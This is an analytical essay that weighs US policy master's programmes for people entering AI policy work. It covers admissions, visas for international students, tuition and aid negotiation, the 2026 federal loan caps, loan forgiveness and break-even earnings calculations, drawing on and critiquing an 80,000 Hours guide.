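Suppose a software engineer with five years at a technology company and no policy contacts has offers from Georgetown's security studies program and Harvard's MPP. At Georgetown, the engineer could work in Washington for most of the 21-month degree, perhaps at CSET, where a technical background would be useful. A Harvard student could spend the summer there, which is about three months of a degree of the same length. Harvard's name would help a career changer, but policymakers rate Georgetown at least as highly. Georgetown is the better choice unless the engineer wants to be able to return to industry or academia, where Harvard's name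 probably counts for more.

The choice is harder for a former congressional staffer with three years in a House office. The staffer already knows how Congress works and whom to call, so by the guide's reasoning Harvard becomes more attractive. Its well-known name and contacts outside Congress could help with a move to an agency or think tank. But with three years of experience, the staffer would benefit less from the name than the engineer would. If the staffer could get a good AI policy job now, Georgetown would let them take it and study in the evening, while Harvard would probably mean giving it up. Without such a job, the two schools are close enough that financial aid could reasonably decide between them.

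### Getting in

Policy master's programs are easier to get into than their reputations suggest. The guide estimates acceptance rates of 15–50% at top schools and up to about 80% at less selective ones, based on online research and conversations with admissions staff. It puts Georgetown's security degree and the SAIS degree at about 50%. Successful applicants at Georgetown have an average undergraduate GPA (grade average, out of 4) of 3.65. Even at Princeton, which is far more selective, about a quarter of students admitted to the main program have a GPA of 3.6 or lower.

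The guide takes some of its scores for the GRE, a standard graduate admissions test, from GradCafe, a website where applicants report their own results. The GradCafe samples range from 23 people at Georgetown to 55 at George Washington, and combine several degrees at each university. Georgetown's median quantitative score on GradCafe is 160, but the average reported by its security studies program is 156. GradCafe seems to understate scores at Johns Hopkins, where the middle half of its users scored 152–164, compared with 158–168 in the school's own figures. These gaps of four to six points are large enough to make a program's own figures the better source where they exist.

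Georgetown's final deadline for autumn 2027 is 15 January 2027. The guide recommends giving referees at least six to eight weeks, so applicants should already have asked them. Most schools want two or three letters, usually with one from a professor and one from an employer. In 2023 the GRE was optional at Georgetown, SAIS, George Washington and American. Princeton and Yale required it, and Harvard and Stanford accepted either the GRE or the GMAT, a similar test. The guide recommends taking a test even where it is optional, because a good score can also bring more financial aid. Scores take about two weeks to arrive.

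80,000 Hours' guide advises applicants to be specific about their career plans in the statement of purpose, even to the point of exaggerating their certainty. A specific plan does make a better essay, but applicants can present one as their current best guess without exaggerating. A reviewer who had worked in admissions said that schools judge the application as a whole, apart from some obvious cut-offs such as a GPA below 3.0.

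### International students

The guide's strongest argument for Georgetown applies much less to students from abroad. Most come on an F-1 student visa, which according to the guide allows only on-campus work for the first two semesters. Those studying full-time must also take three courses each semester, as Georgetown University's *Why CSS* explains, so they can't easily take fewer courses to fit around a full-time job. A campus employer like CSET is therefore more valuable to them than evening classes.

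After graduating, F-1 students can work in the US for up to a year through Optional Practical Training (OPT). Graduates of degrees that the government classifies as STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) can work for two more years, which gives them longer to find an employer willing to sponsor another visa. Each degree is classified individually, and its title doesn't always make the classification obvious. The guide's example is Georgetown's MPP, a public policy degree classified as STEM. Georgetown also advertises the two-year extension for a professional program that includes a course on counterterrorism and intelligence. Applicants should ask the admissions office about the exact degree they want, since a STEM-classified MPP could suit them better than the guide's top pick.

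The extension doesn't remove the citizenship barrier to federal jobs, and Georgetown warns its international students that they also can't hold jobs outside the federal government that require a US security clearance. They can still take jobs that need no clearance at think tanks, universities, companies and advocacy groups, and some graduates work for their own governments.

The guide's account of visas dates from 2023. Federal regulations set the rules for OPT, and an administration can change them without a new law. A student who starts in autumn 2027 would normally finish in 2029, so even the rules in force in late 2026 don't guarantee one year of work after the degree, let alone three. Before accepting an offer, an international student should check the current rules with the university's visa office and consider whether the degree would still be worth its price if they had to leave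 the US soon after graduating.

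## What a degree costs and whether it pays: tuition, aid and earnings data

Tuition at the schools 80,000 Hours recommends has risen by 10–13% since 2023–24, the year covered by the guide's price table. The table below compares the guide's totals for four two-year degrees with the cost of the whole degree at 2026–27 rates.

| Degree | Guide's total, 2023–24 | Total at 2026–27 rates | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
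| Georgetown, Security Studies | $88,300 | $99,300 | 12% |
| Georgetown, MPP | $113,000 | $124,800 | 10% |
| Harvard, MPP | $115,320 | $128,680 | 12% |
| Columbia, International Affairs | $131,100 | $148,400 | 13% |

The newer rates come from Georgetown University's *Admissions and Tuition*, Georgetown McCourt School's *Tuition, Fees, and Financial Aid*, Harvard Kennedy School's *Tuition and Fees* and Columbia SIPA, whose figure was provisional in February 2026. The guide's other 2023–24 totals include $119,900 at SAIS, $79,800 for George Washington's security degree and about $75,000 for American University's MPA. George Mason charged Virginia residents about half what it charged other students.

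Students who start in autumn 2027 will probably pay more than the table shows. Georgetown's latest increase was 4%, and two more of the same size would bring the security degree to about $105,000.

Tuition is only part of the cost. Harvard Kennedy School estimates that an MPP student needs $103,759 for the 2026–27 academic year, including $26,568 for nine months of living expenses and $4,954 for health insurance. Two years at that rate cost about $207,500.

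Princeton and Yale charge their policy students no tuition. Princeton SPIA's *What It Means to Graduate Debt-Free* (2026) confirms that its graduate degrees still come with full funding and a living stipend. Anschell, a grantmaker who had just been through the application process, puts the stipend at $35,000 a year in the Forum post *Policy school can be a really good deal*. Princeton also provides health care and $850 a week for students who take an unpaid summer internship. Yale's stipend was up to $27,000 a year.

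### Paying by the credit

Georgetown charges by the credit, so a three-credit course in the security program costs $8,274. A full-time student takes nine credits a semester and pays $24,822, while a part-time student takes six and pays $16,548. Both need 36 credits, so they pay the same total, except that the part-time student may take more credits after rates rise. The MPP requires 48 credits and costs about $25,600 more, even though each credit is slightly cheaper. Harvard charges a flat fee for 12 to 24 credits a semester, so within that range students can take extra courses for free but don't save money by taking fewer.

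Lost pay can cost more than tuition. Someone earning $70,000 a year who stops working for two years gives up $140,000 before tax. Working half-time at the same rate of pay recovers $70,000 of that, which is more than the largest scholarship the security program usually awards. The guide's emphasis on evening classes and light workloads is therefore good financial advice as well as career advice, provided the student finds a job.

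### Aid from the school, and asking for more

80,000 Hours writes that many students pay less than the sticker price. In Georgetown's security program, about 30% of the incoming class has merit aid, and most awards cover 12.5–40% of tuition, or about $12,400 to $39,700 at current rates. The awards don't cover living expenses. Since most students get no merit aid, applicants should plan on paying full tuition unless they are offered aid.

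The guide recommends asking for more aid after admission, because schools want admitted students to enrol and won't withdraw an offer over a polite request. It reports that at least six students in Georgetown's security program got an increase, always of 12.5 to 15 percentage points. One student, who had no aid at first, shared admission letters from Oxford and Berkeley, where the degree would have cost about $20,000 less, and aid offers from three other schools, then met the program's directors and received 12.5%. Another went from 25% to 40% after sharing letters from Johns Hopkins, Columbia, George Washington and several European programs. That increase would be worth about $14,900 today.

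These cases show that Georgetown sometimes agrees, but not how often, because the guide doesn't count the students who asked and got nothing. Asking is still worthwhile, since it takes only an email. The guide suggests naming a specific price at which the student would enrol, and checking whether an "aid package" includes loans, which some schools mix in with grants to make the price look lower. It also cites a professional with admissions experience who said that universities often have more aid per offer for autumn entrants than for spring ones.

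Bargaining is less promising at Harvard. Applicants there request scholarships before they receive an admission decision, and Harvard Kennedy School warns that there are very few opportunities afterwards. The guide lists Harvard among the more generous top schools, along with Georgetown and Tufts, and calls Columbia "very stingy". Anschell found that Harvard was not generous. A dean said that only eight of the roughly 500 people admitted to the MPP each year received full funding. When asked whether the school could match another's full-tuition offer, the dean laughed and said, "just go to the other school". Both accounts are anecdotal, and both could be true if Harvard gives many small awards and few large ones. But the dean's number is more useful than the guide's impression for someone who needs most of the cost covered.

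A few separate scholarships pay full tuition. In 2023 these included the McHenry fellowship at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, the Public Service Fellows scholarship at SAIS, and Stanford's Knight-Hennessy program, which also pays a stipend. Such awards are often highly competitive, according to the guide.

### Money from employers, government and foundations

According to the guide, about 90% of universities pay at least part of their employees' graduate tuition, which makes staff jobs at university think tanks unusually attractive. Someone employed at Georgetown's CSET could do AI policy research during the day and study in the evening with help from the university on tuition. Tuition benefits above $5,250 a year count as taxable income. Defence contractors and consulting firms commonly pay $5,000–$10,000 a year towards tuition, but often require the employee to stay for several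 years.

Some government scholarships pay more but require recipients to work for the government afterwards. The terms below are those the guide gave in 2023.

| Scholarship | What it pays | Work required afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Truman | Up to $30,000 | Three of the next seven years in public service |
| Rangel or Pickering | Support for a two-year master's, plus two internships | Five years as a Foreign Service officer |
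| CIA Graduate Scholarship | Up to $18,000 a year | 1.5 times the length of the degree |
| SMART (Defense Department) | Full tuition and $25,000–$38,000 a year | The length of the degree |
| CyberCorps | Tuition and $34,000 a year | The length of the scholarship, in government cybersecurity |

Few of these suit a typical AI policy student. SMART is for science and engineering degrees, Truman applicants need a nomination from their undergraduate college, and the Foreign Service obligation is longer than many people would want in a fast-moving field. CyberCorps is a better fit for someone who wants to work on AI and security, and Georgetown University still advertises it to security studies students. An older Georgetown page, *Financial Aid*, listed a 40% tuition discount for Rangel and Pickering fellows. The current admissions page doesn't mention either fellowship, so applicants may want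 to check that the discount still exists.

The guide warns that scholarship recipients who leave government early must repay some or all of the money. Since the 2025 cuts, students should also ask what happens if no agency hires them, because a scholarship that turns into a loan when a graduate can't find a qualifying job is much riskier when the government workforce is shrinking.

Among private funders, the guide recommends Open Philanthropy, which supported people preparing for work on biosecurity or the long-term future, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which occasionally paid for graduate degrees. It encourages people who are unsure to apply because many underestimate their chances. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, so any scholarships still open would be under that name. The Robertson Foundation for Government also paid tuition, a stipend and $5,000 for a federal internship,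 but only at four partner universities.

Studying abroad costs less. The guide gives total tuition of about $38,200 for a one-year degree at King's College London, $43,000 at Cambridge and $60,300 at Oxford, and about $3,200 for two years at ETH Zurich. But students who go abroad give up the contacts and Washington jobs that are the main reasons to get the degree. The guide also advises most people against the fully funded master's programs in Beijing, because time in China can delay or prevent a US security clearance.

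### Federal loans since July 2026

The guide's advice on borrowing is out of date. It tells students to start with federal Direct loans and Grad PLUS loans, which previously let graduate students borrow up to the full cost of attendance. Congress's 2025 tax and spending law ended Grad PLUS for new borrowers from 1 July 2026. According to Clarkson University's *Graduate Student Financial Aid Guide*, students who received a Grad PLUS loan before that date can keep using Grad PLUS until June 2029 at the latest, but only if they stay in the same program, so someone who starts a master's in 2027 can't use it.

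The law also capped other federal loans. Grand Valley State University's *New U.S. Department of Education Rule Related to Student Loans* (2026) gives the limits as $20,500 a year and $100,000 in total for most graduate students, and $50,000 a year and $200,000 in total for students in "professional" programs. The American Council on Education's *Education Department’s Final Rule on Financial Aid* (2026) lists the 11 professional fields, which include law, medicine and theology, but not public policy or international relations.

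In June 2026 a federal judge blocked part of the rule but declined to remove the caps altogether, according to The College Fix's *Judge issues limited block on new graduate student loan caps* (2026). Nursing and physical therapy are among the fields that gained the higher limit, according to ABC News' *Nursing gains 'professional' label for student loans after judge's ruling* (2026). An earlier ABC News report also named public health. Policy students should plan on a limit of $20,500 a year unless a school's financial aid office confirms a higher one. For someone interested in pandemics, a public health degree may now be easier to finance than the policy degrees the guide prefers.

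For a two-year degree, the annual cap on federal loans matters more than the total cap, because it limits a policy student to $41,000 over the two years. A full-time security studies student at Georgetown pays about $49,600 a year in tuition, so after borrowing the maximum they still need $29,100 a year for tuition, plus all their living expenses. At Harvard, the gap between the federal loan and the estimated cost of attendance is about $83,300 a year. A law student can borrow up to $50,000 a year, so law school has become easier to finance with federal loans than a policy master's, even though it takes a year longer.

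Faegre Drinker's *Federal Student Loan Program Changes to Take Effect on July 1* explains that the new rules reduce loans for anyone enrolled less than full-time. If the reduction is proportional, a Georgetown student taking six credits instead of nine could borrow about $13,700 a year towards $33,100 in tuition. A salary could cover the rest, but a part-time student without a good job could struggle to pay it.

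Private loans may not fill the gap. Krupnick's *Nowhere to turn* (2026) reports that many private lenders are wary of students in fields that may not lead to high earnings. The article is mainly about health care, but junior policy jobs also pay modestly compared with the price of the degree. The US Department of Education's *RISE Final Rule Fact Sheet* presents the rule as a way to encourage universities to lower tuition, but Georgetown's security program raised its price by 4% for the first year under the caps.

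### Loan forgiveness

Public Service Loan Forgiveness cancels the remaining balance on federal Direct loans after the borrower makes 120 qualifying monthly payments while working full-time for a government or nonprofit. The guide warns that less than 3% of applicants get it, based on the loan servicer's approval of 6,493 of the 227,382 borrowers who applied.

The 3% figure covers early applications, so it greatly understates an eligible borrower's chance today of eventually receiving forgiveness. Congress created the program in 2007, so nobody could complete ten years of payments before late 2017, and many early applicants applied too soon or had the wrong loans or repayment plan. Of the rejections, 59% were for payments that didn't qualify, 26% for missing information and 11% for ineligible loans. The Biden administration later relaxed the rules temporarily to count many past payments, and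 by October 2024 more than a million borrowers had received forgiveness.

The loan caps are now a better reason not to rely on forgiveness. At an assumed 8% interest rate, payments of about $500 a month clear a $41,000 loan in ten years, leaving nothing to forgive. Forgiveness would mainly help people with low salaries or large undergraduate debts. It also doesn't apply to private loans, which students will need more often. Someone who graduates in 2029 couldn't finish 120 payments until 2039, and the government will have several more chances to change the rules before then.

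Loan repayment by an employer is quicker. In 2023, federal agencies and House offices could repay up to $10,000 a year, though House offices often paid less. An agency paying the maximum would clear a $41,000 loan in about five years, before counting tax, but agencies can choose not to offer repayment.

### What the earnings figures show

The guide cites two figures as evidence that people with graduate degrees earn more. Congressional staff with a master's earn about $15,000 a year more on average than those with only a bachelor's. In 2014, the median federal employee with a degree beyond a bachelor's earned $106,846, 19% more than the median for those with a bachelor's.

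Like the federal promotion figures, these comparisons don't separate the effect of a degree from the effects of age and ability. The federal figure also includes lawyers, doctors and scientists with PhDs. A better study would track people's pay before and after the degree, or compare students with similar people who didn't enrol. The guide cites no study of either kind.

We can calculate how large the pay gain would have to be for the degree to pay off, even without a good estimate of the actual gain. The example is a 26-year-old who earns $70,000 a year in Washington and would keep earning that for the next two years without a degree. The calculation assumes that tax takes 30% of both pay and stipends, living expenses are the same everywhere, and tuition stays at 2026–27 rates. It leaves out interest and inflation. The last column assumes a raise of $7,500 a year, which is correct if the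 degree caused half of the $15,000 gap in Congress.

| Plan | Net cost | Annual raise needed to break even in 10 years | Years to break even on a $7,500 raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, no job | $49,000 | $7,000 | 9 |
| Georgetown, full-time job, 40% aid | $59,600 | $8,500 | 11 |
| Georgetown, full-time job, no aid | $99,300 | $14,200 | 19 |
| Georgetown, half-time job, no aid | $148,300 | $21,200 | 28 |
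| Georgetown, no job, no aid | $197,300 | $28,200 | 38 |
| Harvard, no job, no aid | $226,700 | $32,400 | 43 |

The half is an arbitrary choice, but a different fraction wouldn't change the order of the plans. Keeping a full-time job while studying at Georgetown is worth $98,000 after tax, about as much as free tuition. A student who pays full price and doesn't work would need a raise almost twice as large as the raw pay gap in Congress to break even in ten years.

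The results depend heavily on the starting salary. Someone with no job to give up loses little or no income by studying. A software engineer earning $150,000 would lose $210,000 after tax by leaving work for two years, and might then earn less in policy than before. For the engineer, the degree is probably a cost of moving into more useful work rather than a financial investment.

The guide links to one critical article, which it describes as mainly about salary and employability at average programs. This may be Mic's *A Graduate Degree in Public Policy Is Not Worth Your Time*, which fits that description. The writer, a Harvard graduate who had worked at the State Department, argues that policy degrees don't guarantee public service jobs, that law and business graduates earn more, and that employers want specialised knowledge. The writer got a job on the Middle East because of research and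 work in Morocco and Syria, not because of the degree.

The article draws on one person's career and doesn't compare lawyers' higher salaries with the cost of an extra year of school. Its $30,000 debt figure is less than a third of current tuition for Georgetown's security degree. But its point about specialised experience is sound and supports the guide's advice to work during the degree.

### Funding or school quality

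Chris Blattman would mostly choose the school that offers the most money. He thinks Harvard, Chicago, Columbia and SAIS differ little in quality, and that "even the Harvard brand is not worth $50-100k in debt". The guide agrees that cost matters but says schools can differ substantially in value, so applicants shouldn't look only at the price.

Blattman and the guide disagree less than it seems, because he is comparing elite schools with one another, while the guide's list runs from Harvard to George Mason. Among elite schools, the case for his advice has grown stronger since 2023, because prices are higher and federal loans no longer cover the difference. The guide's preference for jobs during the degree also suggests that a better chance of AI policy work is a stronger reason to give up a large scholarship than a more famous name is.

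Anschell argues that too few people apply to the schools that charge nothing, and estimates that Harvard's MPP gets three times as many applications as Princeton's MPA and seven times as many as Yale's MPP. The estimate is based on class sizes of 243, 70 and 35, and assumes similar acceptance rates. If Princeton and Yale accept a smaller share of applicants than Harvard, as their funding might suggest, the gap is smaller than estimated.

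The advice to apply doesn't depend on that estimate. Anschell spent about 40 hours applying to four schools, not counting GRE study, and paid no application fee at Princeton or Yale. Each application therefore takes perhaps ten hours, and even a 5% chance of avoiding $99,300 in tuition is worth about $5,000 on average. A fully funded offer can also help in bargaining with other schools. One of Anschell's friends used Howard University's offer of full tuition and a $35,000 stipend to get a matching amount from another school.

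Anschell wrote the post before attending policy school, but has since acted on its advice. Princeton SPIA (2026) lists Anschell in the class of 2027, with plans to return to Coefficient Giving to work on farmed animal welfare. For a newcomer to AI policy without a job to return to, Princeton's main disadvantage is its distance from Washington, though remote work could reduce that disadvantage. A dean at one of the schools Anschell considered said that it was fairly common for students to work 20 hours a week, and that some worked full-time.

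Princeton is therefore the better deal for a newcomer who would pay full price at Georgetown and might not find a job there. Georgetown is more attractive for someone who already has a full-time AI policy job in Washington. In the example above, Georgetown costs a student who keeps their job and gets 40% aid only about $10,600 more than Princeton would, and the student finishes with two more years of relevant experience.
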